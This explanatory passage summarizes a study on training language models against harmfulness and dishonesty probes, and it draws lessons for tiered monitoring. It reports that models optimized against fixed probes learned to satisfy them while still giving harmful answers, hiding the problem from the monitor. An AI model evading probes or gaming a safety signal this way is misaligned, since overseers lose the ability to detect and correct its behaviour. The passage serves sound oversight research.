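Discarding a flagged checkpoint puts much weaker pressure on the model than using the signal as a training objective. A decision to keep or discard provides at most one bit of information, while a gradient specifies a change to every weight being trained. If a probe can keep working under direct training, it might also keep working after occasional repairs.

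*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, tested this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. At each training step, the model generated answers, a probe scored the activations, and training adjusted the model to lower the score. A second term in the objective kept the model's behavior on ordinary requests close to the original. The researchers tested one version with a fixed probe and another in which they updated the probe after every step.

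The fixed probes failed as a training signal. The models learned to satisfy them almost perfectly, but a separate measure of harmful answers, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. A developer who watched only the probes would have concluded that the models had stopped giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary, the same kind of shift that defeated the fixed threshold in the earlier two-number example.

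Updating the probes worked far better. Harmful answers became much less common, and Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe type. The researchers then fitted new probes from scratch to check whether the properties were still detectable.

| Property | AUC of a new probe before training | AUC of a new probe after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, two models | 0.88 and 0.89 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
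| Dishonesty, one model | 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

New probes could also detect harmfulness in the models that had evaded a fixed probe, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, so the information was still present in a form the old probe could not detect. This is evidence against the rule, which the study attributes to Mowshowitz, that developers should never train on interpretability signals.

The study's setup differed greatly from a frontier training run. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained small additions to their weights for only 30 to 50 steps. They examined two properties with plenty of labeled examples, and none of the models was known to be deceptive. The researchers leave open whether the result would hold under stronger optimization.

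Some improvements were also less impressive than their scores. Models trained against harmfulness probes rarely refused harmful requests. One responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others often produced garbled text. The honest answers were more coherent, but the near-perfect detection of dishonesty was on examples in which the model had been told to lie. On a test of lying under pressure, new probes had an AUC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterward.

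For tiered monitoring, the study supports checking a repaired model with a new probe rather than the one that raised the alarm. The new probe should use labels that don't come from the model's own answers to the original test, since the repair may have changed those answers without removing the problem. A developer could also reserve one probe and one behavioral test for audits and never use their results to choose a repair. If the everyday signal improved after a repair but the reserved measurements didn't, the developer would have reason to suspect that the repair had only hidden the problem.
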